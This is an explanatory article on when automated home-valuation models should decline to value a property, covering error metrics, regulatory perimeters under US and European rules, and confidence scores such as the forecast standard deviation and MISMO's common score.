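# When an Automated Valuation Model Should Decline to Value an Asset

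## How automated valuation works and what declining a value means

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates what an asset, usually a home, would sell for on a given date. It works only from data, so nobody visits the property, and nobody adjusts the result once the program has started. The European AVM Alliance's *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* distinguishes AVMs from surveyors' valuations by this lack of human involvement. Most AVMs value housing because homes sell often enough, and are similar enough, for a program to learn from past sales. Where homes rarely sell or are unlike any others nearby, the estimates get worse, and there may be a case for returning no value.

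Mortgage lenders are among the heaviest users of AVMs. The home secures the loan, so a lender needs to know what it would sell for. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *The State of Automated Valuation Models in the Age of Big Data* (2019) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $125,000 for a home and borrows $100,000. The loan is 80% of the price, but if the home is worth only $100,000, the loan is 100% of its value and the lender has no cushion if the borrower defaults. American lenders use AVMs for home-equity credit, for some refinancing and for checking appraisals. Investors use them to value whole portfolios of mortgaged homes. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* that appraisers could not value whole portfolios by hand at regular intervals.

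Owners mostly see AVM estimates on property websites. Zillow, the American listings company, publishes free estimates for 116 million homes and warns that they are not appraisals. Tax assessors have a harder job because they must value every home in their area, although only some have sold. A lender who distrusts an estimate can order an appraisal or refuse the loan, but an assessor cannot leave a house off the tax roll, so declining can only mean having a person value it.

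### From past sales to an estimate

Every AVM starts from records of past prices or valuations, along with some facts about each property. The methods differ in how they use this information to value a particular home.

One method looks for comparable sales, as an appraiser does. Stang, Krämer and colleagues (2022), in *From human business to machine learning*, built a simple version for Germany. Their program discards every property that is more than 20 km away, of another type, valued more than five years ago, or more than one grade apart in condition or quality. It scores the rest on seven features, each out of 100. A property 4 km away gets 80 points for distance, and one built three years earlier gets 70 for age. The program then averages the values of the five highest-scoring properties, the legal minimum in Germany for this kind of valuation. Newer programs learn from data which comparables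 to pick, and *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improves significantly on fixed rules.

Regression uses all the sales at once and estimates what each characteristic adds to the price:

price = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

Here each x is a characteristic, such as floor area, and each b is the value of one unit of it. Economists call this a hedonic model. In an invented example, a model that starts at $60,000 and adds $1,500 per square metre and $20,000 for a garage would value a 100-square-metre home with a garage at $230,000. An extra square metre may be worth more in a city than in a village, but the model captures this only if the modeller writes it into the equation. Stang and colleagues had 36 variables, which make 630 possible pairs, and 327 districts in which each pair might behave differently, so there were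 about 206,000 combinations to check by hand.

Boosted trees find such combinations automatically. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the living area 1,224.5 square feet or less?) that ends in a "leaf" holding a price. Boosting adds more trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values homes in and around Chicago, explains its method with a house of 1,629 square feet built in 1997. The first tree values it at $184,306. The second adds $3,322, for a total of $187,627 after rounding. Eight more trees bring the estimate to about $199,000, but the house sold for $189,900. The later trees moved the estimate away from the sale price, which can happen because each tree reduces the error across all the sales together. Working models use many more than ten trees.

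Stang and colleagues ran these methods, along with a regression that can fit curves, on 1.2 million German valuations, and tested each model on the quarters of 2020 not yet included in its training data.

| Method | Median error | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable properties | 16.2% | 33% | 59% |
| Regression | 13.1% | 39% | 69% |
| Regression with curves | 12.0% | 43% | 73% |
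| Boosted trees | 10.8% | 47% | 78% |

The table compares each program's values with an appraiser's, not with sale prices. Boosted trees had the lowest average error in 79% of districts. Most of the exceptions were districts with few observations, where one of the regressions often did better. *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found an average error of 20.8% for boosted trees and 24.9% for regression on 2025 sales in Cook County, but the two models also processed the data differently, which may explain part of the gap. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) ranks boosted trees ahead of neural networks for house prices, though Zillow uses a neural network.

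These calculations rarely fail to produce a value. A search for comparables may find none, but a regression applies its coefficient to any floor area, even one five times larger than any in the records. A decision tree assigns every property to some leaf, so it values a castle at roughly the price of the largest ordinary houses. For the program to decline to value the castle, someone has to add a rule that makes it do so.

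### Measuring the error

The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the benchmark, divided by the benchmark. If the benchmark is a sale price of $300,000, an estimate of $330,000 has an error of +10%. The fair way to measure error is a back-test, which compares estimates with later sale prices that were not in the model's data.

The median absolute percentage error is the middle error when all the errors are sorted by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. For homes not on the market, Zillow's figure in July 2025 was 7.01%, meaning that half the estimates were closer than that to the sale price and half were further off. Of these estimates, 62.7% were within 10% of the sale price and 83.2% were within 20%. The other 16.8%, about one in six, missed by more than 20%. The share of estimates that miss by more than a stated amount is called the large-error rate.

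A reader who saw only the 7% would hardly guess that. Clear Capital's *AVM Testing*, a glossary from a company that sells AVMs, also says that the median hides the worst misses, and that the makers of free consumer models favour it because it makes their models look better. An average reflects the size of each miss, but it can still hide how a model performs on a whole group of homes. In Cook County, the boosted trees valued the cheapest tenth of homes at a median of 19% above their 2025 sale prices, and every other tenth somewhat below.

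For homes already listed for sale, Zillow's median error was 1.83%, and about 1% of estimates missed by more than 20%. The program can use the listing, which is a strong clue to the eventual price. The gap between listed and unlisted homes has not closed since. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, a guide for sellers in Naperville, Illinois, gives Zillow's median errors for August 2026 as 1.78% for listed homes and 7.20% for the rest.

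Hit rate, or coverage, is the share of requested assets for which the model returns a value that the user accepts. The European AVM Alliance instead applies "hit rate" to any value the program produces, and "success rate" to values that also pass the user's own rules. The stricter count is more useful for studying when a model should decline, because a value the lender refuses to rely on is no more useful to it than no value. According to Clear Capital, a substantial number of misses happen because the program cannot match the address, rather than because the model declined to value the asset.

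There is usually a trade-off between accuracy and hit rate. The Mortgage Bankers Association gives the example of a lender who submits 100 properties and gets little help from either a provider that returns 100 unreliable values or one that returns a single excellent value. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the hit rate. The Association's own figures for 2018 were a hit rate near 95%, with over 90% of values within 10% of the benchmark, but these averages cover only the better half of the providers in each test.

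All these measures describe a batch of estimates in hindsight. The forecast standard deviation (FSD) is instead a prediction of how far a single estimate's percentage error is likely to spread. *Metrics Matter* (Gordon, 2005), written from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, gives the standard interpretation that with an FSD of 10%, about 68% of sale prices should fall within 10% of the estimate. If the estimate is $300,000, about 68% of such homes should sell for between $270,000 and $330,000, which leaves nearly a third outside that range even when the FSD is accurate. About 95% should sell for between $240,000 and $360,000.

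Vendors often subtract the FSD from 100 and call the result a confidence score, so an FSD of 7% becomes a score of 93. A score of 93 does not mean the estimate has a 93% chance of being right. Lenders commonly use the score as a cut-off, but each vendor estimates the FSD in its own way.

### Why an estimate can be bad

Suppose three homes each sell for 25% less than the model's estimate. A back-test records the same error for each, though the causes differ. The first home is a converted chapel, and the model's training data contains no others. The second is an ordinary flat that attracted only one bidder. The third is an ordinary house whose rotten roof isn't mentioned in any record.

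The chapel is unlike the data the model was trained on. More sales of unusual buildings would help if they existed, and so might another method or a valuer who can reason about how a buyer would use the nave. People usually have this kind of case in mind when they say that a model should decline. But a person may not do better. The Mortgage Bankers Association lists unique, expensive, distressed and rural properties as hard to value, and adds that scarce data make any valuation difficult, including an appraiser's.

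The model's estimate for the flat was sound, and the miss came from noise in the sale price. The European AVM Alliance calls this random error. The same property could sell for different prices at the same moment, depending on who is looking and what they know. Hjort and colleagues also mention bidding tactics and the weather around the day of the open house. An appraiser would have valued the flat much as the model did and missed by as much, so paying for an appraisal would not help, and better data would help little. The user needs a range wide enough to allow for such sales.

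AVMs often lack facts that any visitor to a house would notice, such as a rotten roof. Hjort and colleagues give the floor plan and the standard of the interior as examples, and Zillow says that its estimates do not reflect unreported remodelling. An inspection would supply the missing facts, and a few photographs or a question to the owner might do so for less. But a test for unusual assets will not flag the house with the rotten roof, because it looks normal in every field of the AVM's data.

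The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that a low confidence score marks a property as uncertain for any valuation method, not just for the model. That is plausible for the chapel and the flat but wrong for the roof, where the uncertainty is specific to the model and a visit removes most of it. Sending all three homes to an appraiser means paying three fees, and only the fee for checking the roof is clearly well spent.

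### What declining does to the numbers

Declining, or abstaining, means returning no value that anyone may rely on and making that clear. The asset should then go to another method or to a person, a step called routing. People can easily credit declining with an improvement it has not made, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model values 100 homes. Its average error is 4% on the 60 easy ones and 15% on the 40 hard ones, so its overall average error is (60 × 4% + 40 × 15%) / 100 = 8.4%. If the model declines to value the 40 hard homes, its average error on the homes it accepts drops to 4% and its hit rate drops to 60%. A vendor could advertise that the error has more than halved, but the model is no better than before, because its estimates for the 60 easy homes are the same.

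Whether declining helps anyone depends on what happens to the 40 homes the model declines. The whole-system error is the average across all 100 homes, whether the model or a person valued them. If people value the 40 with an average error of 10%, the whole-system error is (60 × 4% + 40 × 10%) / 100 = 6.4%. That is two percentage points lower than if the model had valued every home, and the improvement comes entirely from the people's valuations. If people err by 15%, as the model would on those homes, the whole-system error is 8.4% again, and their fees haven't improved accuracy. If they err by 20%, it rises to 10.4%, so declining has made valuations worse. If nobody values the 40 homes, they are left without a value and the whole-system error can't be calculated.

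In general, with h for the hit rate:

whole-system error = h × (error on accepted assets) + (1 − h) × (people's error on declined assets)

The sum works for averages but not for medians, which cannot be combined in this way.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes the model identifies the hard homes perfectly. Suppose instead that the model declines twenty hard homes and twenty easy ones, and that appraisers are as accurate as the model on the easy ones. The error is then about 7.7% on the homes the model accepts and 7.4% for the whole system, so the same number of appraisals reduces the error by only half as much as in the original example.

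This arithmetic is not in dispute, but people disagree about who should decide when a model declines, and on what basis. One view is that an institution should define an approved perimeter in advance, listing the assets, places, price ranges and uses for which it has tested the model, and decline everything else. Another is that the decision should be made asset by asset, with a confidence score attached to each estimate and the user declining those that score below a cut-off. Others would have the model always give a value, with a range wide enough to reflect its uncertainty. Some hold that users are protected by having a qualified valuer take responsibility for every value, whatever program produced it.

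## The case for written limits on what a model may value

People who favour an approved perimeter want a lender to decide, before any borrower applies, which homes its model may value. Suppose a customer wants to borrow $280,000 against a farmhouse on twelve acres. The AVM values the farmhouse at $400,000, so the loan would be a comfortable 70% of its value. An appraiser would charge a fee, take a week or two and perhaps arrive at a lower figure, and the loan officer earns no commission until the loan closes. Both the customer and the officer therefore have reasons to overlook that the model was trained on few farmhouses. But if the lender already has a written rule that the model may not value homes on more than two acres, the officer has to order the appraisal.

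Commercial pressure persists under written limits. A sales director can still push for a limit of fifteen acres. But the director has to make the case for all homes up to that size at once, to colleagues who have the test results in front of them, and any change to the limit is recorded.

Written limits are also easy to audit. An auditor can pull 200 past loans, compare each property with the limits and count those that should have gone to an appraiser. The auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works, which helps because vendors often don't disclose it. American bank regulators acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology.

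Finally, a written limit works independently of the model's confidence score. That score usually comes from the same vendor as the estimate, and often from the same data. If the data include no converted chapels, there are no past errors on chapels from which to predict how far off an estimate for one will be. The model may flag a chapel as unusual, or it may treat it as a large detached house and give it an acceptable confidence score. A written exclusion for converted buildings applies in both cases, provided that some record shows the building was once a chapel.

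### Defining a perimeter step by step

The most complete official instructions for American lenders are in Appendix B of the Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines, which five agencies, including the FDIC (the federal insurer of bank deposits), adopted in 2010. Appendix B lists what a lender's policy should cover but gives no figures. A hypothetical lender that wants to use an AVM for home-equity loans can provide example figures.

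The lender begins by stating the use, because the use determines how large an error it can afford. If the loan is a share L of the estimate, it exceeds the home's true value once the estimate is too high by more than

1/L − 1

If a loan is 60% of the estimate, the model can overvalue the home by 67% before the loan exceeds the home's value. That margin falls to 25% for a loan at 80% of the estimate and 11% at 90%. Falling prices and the cost of selling a repossessed home make the real margins thinner. A model that is good enough for small second loans may therefore be useless for large first ones. The hypothetical lender's written limit is "home-equity loans on owner-occupied homes, with total borrowing of no more than 80% of the estimate". It defines a large error as one of more than 20% in either direction, since a value that is far too low can lead it to reject a sound borrower.

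How an AVM should be tested also depends on its use. Zillow's estimates are much closer to sale prices for listed homes than for unlisted ones, and people who take out home-equity loans have rarely just listed their homes. Under Appendix B, lenders should compare actual sales with estimates the AVM made before it received the sale information. That test is too lenient for home-equity lending, where the estimates should also predate the listing.

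Next the lender chooses the dimensions along which it will draw limits. Its list might look like this:

| Dimension | The model may value | Meant to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Property type | Detached houses, terraced houses and flats | Manufactured homes, converted buildings, homes with shops |
| Region | Counties where the model passed the back-test | Places where nobody has tested it |
| Price band | Estimates from $150,000 to $800,000 | Very cheap and very expensive homes |
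| Age | Homes built since 1920 and at least a year old | Period homes, new homes with no resales nearby |
| Land area | Up to two acres | Farms, land that a builder could develop |
| Recent sales | At least 15 of the same type within two miles in the past year | Markets with too little evidence |
| Data completeness | Type, floor area, land area and year built all on record | Homes for which the program would fill gaps with averages |

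Every limit has to use something the lender knows before the valuation. This is a problem for the price band because no sale price exists yet, so the lender has to rely on the model's own estimate. If the model prices a castle like a large ordinary house, the castle could fall inside the band. The limit on land area will probably exclude it, but the price limit will not.

The lender then divides past sales into segments, such as detached houses in one county, and back-tests the model on each one. It should set the pass mark before seeing any results, because managers who see the results first can choose a pass mark that the segments they care about already meet. Appendix B calls for minimum performance criteria that a lender sets "prior to and independent of the validation process".

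A pass mark needs to allow for the size of the sample. Suppose the lender will accept a large-error rate of up to 12%. The model made 32 large errors in 400 sales of suburban houses and two in 25 sales of lakeside cottages. Both rates are 8%, but two errors in 25 could easily be luck, and a third would have raised the cottage rate to 12%.

The usual remedy is to judge each segment by an upper bound on its true rate. For k large errors in n sales, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a sample would contain k or fewer large errors only 5% of the time:

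Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sales from n. For the cottages, a true rate of 23% gives a 0.1% chance of no large errors, a 1.1% chance of one and a 3.9% chance of two, or about 5% in total. The lender therefore can't rule out that nearly a quarter of the model's cottage values are badly wrong, because even then about one such sample in twenty would have two or fewer large errors.

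| Sales in segment | Large errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within a 12% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 32 | 8% | 10.6% | Yes |
| 200 | 16 | 8% | 11.9% | Just |
| 25 | 2 | 8% | 23.1% | No |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 11.3% | Yes |

The lender lets the model value the suburban houses and sends the cottages to an appraiser. The same calculation gives a minimum sample size. Even if the model makes no large errors, the bound falls below 12% only with at least 24 sales, so a smaller segment cannot pass. A segment with an 8% error rate needs about 200. These figures treat each sale as an independent test, so they understate the sample needed when sales are related. Twenty-five cottages around one lake share a view, a road and perhaps a flood risk, so if the model gets one wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too.

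A back-test can't account for a flood that happened last week, so the lender also needs exclusions that apply regardless of the test results. Appendix B lists examples of when a lender may not use an AVM, such as after a natural disaster or a major economic event. It also lists "non-homogeneous" property, such as an atypical lot size or property type, and any local market or price range where the model's performance falls outside the lender's tolerances. In areas with a lot of fraud, the lender should consider whether it can rely on an AVM.

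The house with the rotten roof passes every limit in the table, but Appendix B still requires someone to find out about the roof. When a lender uses an AVM in place of an appraisal, its evaluation has to address the property's actual physical condition, and the lender may not simply assume that the condition is "average". Its policy should specify what extra information staff must collect, and require another method if that information shows the AVM to be unsuitable.

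If the lender has two AVMs, the policy should also specify which one applies, to prevent what the regulators call value shopping. Suppose the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10%. A loan officer who always picks the higher value will overvalue homes by 5.6% on average, without breaking a rule or using a biased model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overvaluation is still 4%.

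Exceptions are the most likely way for a perimeter to fail. The policy should name a person who may grant them and who earns nothing from the loan. Appendix B calls for this kind of independence in the staff who validate an AVM, who must have no part in making or collecting loans. It seems sensible to let any employee send a home inside the perimeter to an appraiser, but to let only the named person approve using the model for a home outside it, with a written reason. If that person grants forty exceptions a month for farmhouses, the lender should either test the model properly on farmhouses or stop using it to value them.

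The last entry is the date the approval expires. Under Appendix B, lenders should set a testing frequency and criteria for retesting, and a sharp change in the market may require a new test before that date.

### What regulators require

American and European regulators all want lenders to have written criteria for using AVMs, but they leave nearly all the numbers to the lender.

In the United States, part of this has been a legal duty since 1 October 2025. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), applies when mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use an AVM to determine the value of a borrower's main home in deciding on a loan or a securitisation. It does not apply when they merely monitor existing loans. Lenders must adopt policies and controls designed to:

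- justify a high level of confidence in the estimates
- stop people from manipulating the data
- keep conflicts of interest out as far as possible
- test and review random samples of the model's values
- obey the laws against discrimination

The duty also applies when a lender works through another company, according to the credit-union version of the rule in the eCFR's *Quality control standards*.

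The six agencies behind the rule refused to prescribe methods, and most commenters on the draft agreed. Of the minority who did not, one asked for set standards of testing, validation and confidence for judging whether an AVM suited a particular transaction, which comes close to asking for official limits on what an AVM may value. Another wanted to turn the appraisal guidelines, including Appendix B, into a binding rule. The agencies replied that lenders differ too much in size and business for a single set of methods, and that a detailed rule would become unmanageable as the technology changed. They added that lenders could already find detailed advice in Appendix B and in the regulators' guidance on model risk.

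In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the letter banks had relied on since 2011. At the same time, the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew its own handbook booklet on the subject (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

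The Federal Reserve text still contains the main ideas behind written limits. The regulators recommend starting a model's development with a clear statement of purpose and analysing any new use before extending the model to it. They warn that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if people misapply it. They also suggest limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely if a bank has to use it before validating it.

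The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it covers an AVM built from boosted trees but not a language model that values houses from a written description. But the AVM rule seems broad enough to cover the language model too, because it defines an AVM as "any computerized model" that lenders use to determine what a mortgaged home is worth. The regulators also expect banks to apply their own governance to tools that the guidance doesn't cover, and they plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

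The European Union's criteria come from the *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision and still lists the guidelines as in force. They were the first to set such criteria across the EU, according to the *EMF EAA Survey on AVMs in Europe*, published by the mortgage lenders' federation (EMF) and the AVM Alliance (EAA). Under a paragraph quoted by vdp (2023), the association of German Pfandbrief banks, banks should have policies that specify the use of advanced statistical models for each type of collateral. Those policies should take account of a model's track record, the property characteristics it considers, the minimum information it needs and its uncertainty (Open Risk Manual, *Statistical Models for Valuation*).

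The models must meet four criteria. They must be specific to the property and location at a sufficiently detailed level, such as the postcode. They must be accurate, with regular back-tests against actual sale prices. They must draw on a sufficiently large and representative sample of sales, and their data must be up to date and of high quality. Realo, a Belgian company that sells valuations, reproduces this list and declares that its own engine satisfies it. That may be true, but the claim is hard to check because the list doesn't give a number for "sufficiently large". The criteria can also conflict. A postcode with 25 sales a year is specific enough to meet the first criterion, but has far too few sales to show that the model is accurate there.

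Norway's regulator turned the European guidelines into something closer to an eligibility list. In Finanstilsynet's *Requirements for Valuation of Real Estate in Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2021), it told lenders to write criteria for when a model may value a home for a new loan. It expects the criteria to cover, among other things:

- the value of the property
- the size of the loan
- the loan as a share of the property's value
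- the robustness of the model's estimate

Finanstilsynet's circular lets lenders set their own cut-offs, but it requires a valuer to value the property if a loan fails the lender's criteria. Many discussions of AVMs leave out what happens to these declined homes. A lender that buys its model from a vendor must also assess whether the model suits its own portfolio, and every estimate must come with a statement of its uncertainty. Finanstilsynet expected lenders to comply from the start of 2022.

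American rules contain a few hard limits, but they were not designed around the accuracy of any model. Regulators exempt residential transactions of up to $400,000 from the appraisal requirement, and the lender can instead use an evaluation, which may draw on an AVM. A $300,000 converted chapel would qualify. The bank regulators' rules also require no separate appraisal for a loan that qualifies for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. For those loans, the companies' own lists of eligible properties and loans set the limits.

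These limits may soon change. In a March 2026 order, President Trump told the agencies to consider expanding the use of alternative valuation models and AI valuation tools (Federal Register, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, 2026). In August, three lenders' associations asked the agencies to raise the $400,000 threshold to $625,000 and to bring the appraisal guidelines into line with the new model-risk guidance (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations*, 2026). The agencies do not appear to have amended either Appendix B or the AVM rule by early December. If they grant the second request, the most detailed official account of what a perimeter should contain may become much shorter. Written limits resist commercial pressure well from one loan to the next, but the associations' campaign shows that lenders can still lobby to have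 them rewritten.

### Coarse segments and thin ones

The most serious objection is that a segment's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate among some of its homes. Suppose 360 of the 400 suburban houses date from after 1950, and the model made large errors on 20 of them, or 5.6%. The other 40 are older houses that their owners have modernised to very different standards, and the model made large errors on 12 of those, or 30%. The segment still passes, with 32 large errors in 400 sales, or 8%, so the lender relies on the model for the older houses too.

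Splitting the segment by age would expose the problem, but a lender can split segments only so far. Four property types, thirty counties, five price bands, three age bands and two plot sizes make 3,600 combinations. With 50,000 past sales, each combination would have about 14 on average, too few for a segment to pass even with a perfect record. Lenders therefore have to choose between segments too small to test and segments broad enough to hide groups of properties that the model values badly.

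The 12% limit can also exclude homes that the model values well if their segment has few sales. A segment of 25 sales passes only if it contains no large errors. If the true rate of large errors among lakeside cottages is 8%, the same as the suburban houses appear to have, the lender will wrongly exclude the cottages about seven times out of eight. Their owners will then pay for appraisals that may be no more accurate.

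Small lenders have the most difficulty testing an AVM. In the comments on the AVM rule, one contributor argued that most community banks lack the staff to test for discriminatory effects and make too few loans to produce enough data. Having too few loans also limits tests of accuracy. A bank that makes 60 mortgages a year cannot back-test thirty counties on its own loans. It can test on public sales records instead, or pay someone else to, but under Appendix B it should not rely solely on the vendor's account of the model's performance.

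A segment can also pass by luck. If a lender tests 100 segments whose true error rates are all slightly above 12%, up to five can be expected to pass. If a manager can re-test a failed segment on new sales every quarter, it has up to a 19% chance of passing within a year. This is a good reason to set the criteria for re-testing in advance and keep a record of failures.

Written limits may also discourage people from using their judgement. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the bank regulators proposed replacing their guidance on outside suppliers, partly because its detailed examples had turned into checklists. The regulators thought banks were following a process when they should have been exercising judgement. The proposal is not final, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period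 for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced in November that the public would have more time to comment. The proposal doesn't concern AVMs specifically, but the same thing could happen with a perimeter. An employee who sees that a house meets all seven limits may stop asking whether anything is odd about it.

Supporters of written limits can fairly answer the complaint about thin segments by saying that the cottages are excluded because nobody has shown that the model values them well. A lender with other people's deposits at stake should want to see that evidence first. Wrongly admitting a cottage can also leave a loan larger than the home that secures it, which is worse than the fee and delay that come from wrongly excluding one. This argument is weak for a small loan against an expensive cottage, since the valuation would have to be far too high before the lender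 lost anything. But a lender that had properly stated what it uses the model for would already have set a looser limit for such loans.

They can also answer that the limits can change. The lender can keep running the model on cottages without relying on its estimates, and compare them with later sales. This costs very little, but it is slow. At 25 sales a year, the lender needs eight years to collect 200, and by then the early results describe an old version of the model. It could collect 200 sales in one year by pooling cottages from eight counties, but it would have to assume that the model accounts for lakes about equally well in all eight. The pooled cottages would again be a coarse segment, although a more sensible one than a single county's houses of every age.

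The reply works much less well for the 40 modernised houses, which belong to a segment that passed an honest test with a large sample. Stricter discipline about exceptions or re-approval would not exclude them. To catch them, the lender has to look at each house as well as its segment. The regulators seem to have accepted this, since Appendix B calls for minimum confidence scores alongside its exclusions, and Finanstilsynet includes the robustness of the individual estimate among its criteria. Written limits work well for castles, farms and flooded streets, which people can name in advance, but for ordinary-looking homes that the model misvalues, a lender needs evidence about the particular estimate.

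## The case for deciding asset by asset with a confidence score

The suburban houses passed their back-test as a group, although the model did much worse on the 40 older ones. People who favour confidence scores take this as a reason to judge each estimate separately. They would attach an expected error to every estimate and let the user decline those where it is too large. How well a model can value a house depends on how many similar homes have sold nearby, how recently they sold and how far apart their prices were, all of which can change from one street to the next.

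AI Singapore's *Avoiding Costly Mistakes with Uncertainty Quantification for Algorithmic Home Valuations* (2025), an article by Arne Johan Pollestad, gives an example from Virginia Beach. A buyer wants a two-storey house with four bedrooms, and the AVM values it at $500,000 in two different situations. In the first, several almost identical houses have recently sold for about $500,000. In the second, the only recent sales are smaller houses at $400,000 and larger ones at $600,000. The second estimate is riskier, but written limits could easily allow both, because the house has the same type, county and price band either way, and the smaller and larger houses would count towards a minimum number of recent sales.

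A score could also have caught the 40 older houses. If the model's errors follow a normal curve, the older houses' large-error rate of 30% corresponds to an FSD of about 19%, and the newer houses' rate of 5.6% corresponds to an FSD of about 10.5%. A lender that declined every estimate with an FSD above 12% would send the older houses to an appraiser and keep the model's estimates for the rest, even if nobody had thought to set a limit for modernised houses. This works only if the FSD is roughly right for each house.

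### Estimating the FSD from past errors

A single error has no spread, so an FSD has to come from the errors in a group of past estimates that resemble the new one. *Method and apparatus for constructing a forecast standard deviation* (Cagan, 2006), a patent application from a company that sold property data, describes how to calculate an FSD without seeing the model's code.

The vendor collects every home sold over three or six months and runs the model on each, with that home's own sale hidden. It computes the percentage error, v, for each home. Then it divides the homes into groups that the model should value about equally well, using location, property type, price tier and the program's own raw confidence score, which reflects how good the comparable sales were. For a group of n homes:

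FSD = √( Σv² / (n − 1) )

A new home gets the FSD of the group it falls into, and the vendor rebuilds the groups every six months or so.

An ordinary standard deviation measures spread around the average error, but this formula measures it around zero. Cagan gives the example of nine estimates that are all between 6% and 10% too high. Their ordinary standard deviation is only 1.4%, because the errors are similar, while their FSD is 8.6%. A model that consistently overvalues a group of homes therefore gets a poor FSD for them.

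So an "individual" FSD is calculated from a group's past errors, and a supporter of written limits could fairly call that group a segment. The main difference is that the raw confidence score helps define the group, which could put the two Virginia Beach estimates in different groups. Small groups are a problem here too. Cagan keeps splitting groups until another split would leave too few homes, and ends up with thousands. If one of them has 25 sales and an FSD of 10%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.7% to 13.5%, even if the errors are normally distributed.

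Newer methods avoid fixed groups by training a second model to predict the size of the first one's errors. In the version that AI Singapore published, the modeller trains the AVM on four-fifths of the sales, estimates the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every sale has an estimate from a model that was not trained on it. The second model then learns which characteristics go with large errors. It predicts only the size of an error, not its direction. If the AVM predictably values certain homes too high, the modeller should correct the AVM itself.

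Vendors do something similar. Clear Capital models how the spread of possible values that a program finds while making an estimate relates to actual errors. *Confident Processing of Valuations from Distributed Models Systems and Methods* (He, McKay and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from Zillow, uses the spread of comparable homes' prices. If the middle half of those prices runs from $380,000 to $440,000 and the estimate is $400,000, the raw score is 60,000 / 400,000 = 0.15. A second model learns to predict such scores, and the system groups homes with similar scores into bins. It then looks up how large the errors in each bin have been, and treats a value as reliable only if the expected error is below a threshold.

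Using errors from sales the model had not seen matters a great deal. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared several methods on 69 datasets from many fields. One, Plug-In, learned from the model's errors on its own training data, which are misleadingly small. It accepted enough cases to meet its target in only about 41% of runs, and in 8.8% of runs on datasets with fewer than 1,000 records. The other methods met it in about 90% of runs or more. When the methods had to accept half the cases, the best one cut the average squared error by 45.6% and Plug-In cut it by 10.8%, although the comparison counted any run that missed its target as no improvement.

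### Putting vendors' scores on one scale

Cagan complained that some vendors graded their estimates from A to F while others used percentages, so a lender could not tell whether one vendor's B was better than another's 85. The forecast standard deviation (FSD) was meant to solve this, but a vendor can declare one that is too low. If a vendor gives a group of estimates an FSD of 8%, about 68% of them should be within 8% of the sale price, but perhaps only 55% are. Cagan suggests that the vendor may have been optimistic to increase sales, and that the FSD should be raised to 9% or 10%. If the errors are normally distributed, it should be about 10.6%.

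The problem remained fifteen years later. Kennedy (2021), in *AVMetrics response to FHFA RFI*, told the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that the same FSD can indicate very different performance in different AVMs. Kennedy's company, AVMetrics, is paid to test AVMs, so it has an interest in lenders distrusting vendors' figures, but it also sees more of those figures than most. Even a vendor's own documents can be confusing. A 2025 product sheet from ICE, which sells eight AVMs, defines the confidence score as 100 minus the FSD. It describes one model as highly ranked in national tests but lists its FSD as between 75 and 96, probably because the score and FSD columns were swapped.

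In August 2025 MISMO (2025), the standards organization of the American mortgage industry, released a common confidence score. According to Chrisman Commentary (2026), it is the probability that an AVM's value is within 10% of the true market value. A score of 85 therefore means an 85% chance of being that close, which is how many people already misread the old scores. If errors are normal, the two scales compare as follows:

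| FSD | Old score (100 minus FSD) | Common score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 95 |
| 7% | 93 | 85 |
| 10% | 90 | 68 |
| 15% | 85 | 50 |
| 20% | 80 | 38 |

A lender has to rewrite its policy when it changes scales. A minimum score of 85 used to admit estimates with an FSD of up to 15%. On the new scale it admits them only up to about 7%, so a lender that kept the same minimum would order many more appraisals. An error in the other direction would lead it to accept estimates it had previously declined.

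The common score became a final standard in April 2026, and six vendors had adopted it by then, according to MBA Newslink's *MISMO Common Confidence Score Reaches Recommendation Status*. Veros, one of the six, describes it as a replacement for the FSD, whose complexity made it hard to interpret. But Gordon, who used to run Freddie Mac's AVM team, calls the FSD the best measure of an AVM value's expected accuracy in actual use, as quoted in Appraisal Buzz.

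The common score is easier to check than the FSD. A tester can collect every estimate with a score near 85 and count how many fell within 10% of the sale price. This testing is necessary because a vendor's scores can be too optimistic even when they follow a shared definition. MISMO said in May 2025 that it was also developing standards for testing accuracy.

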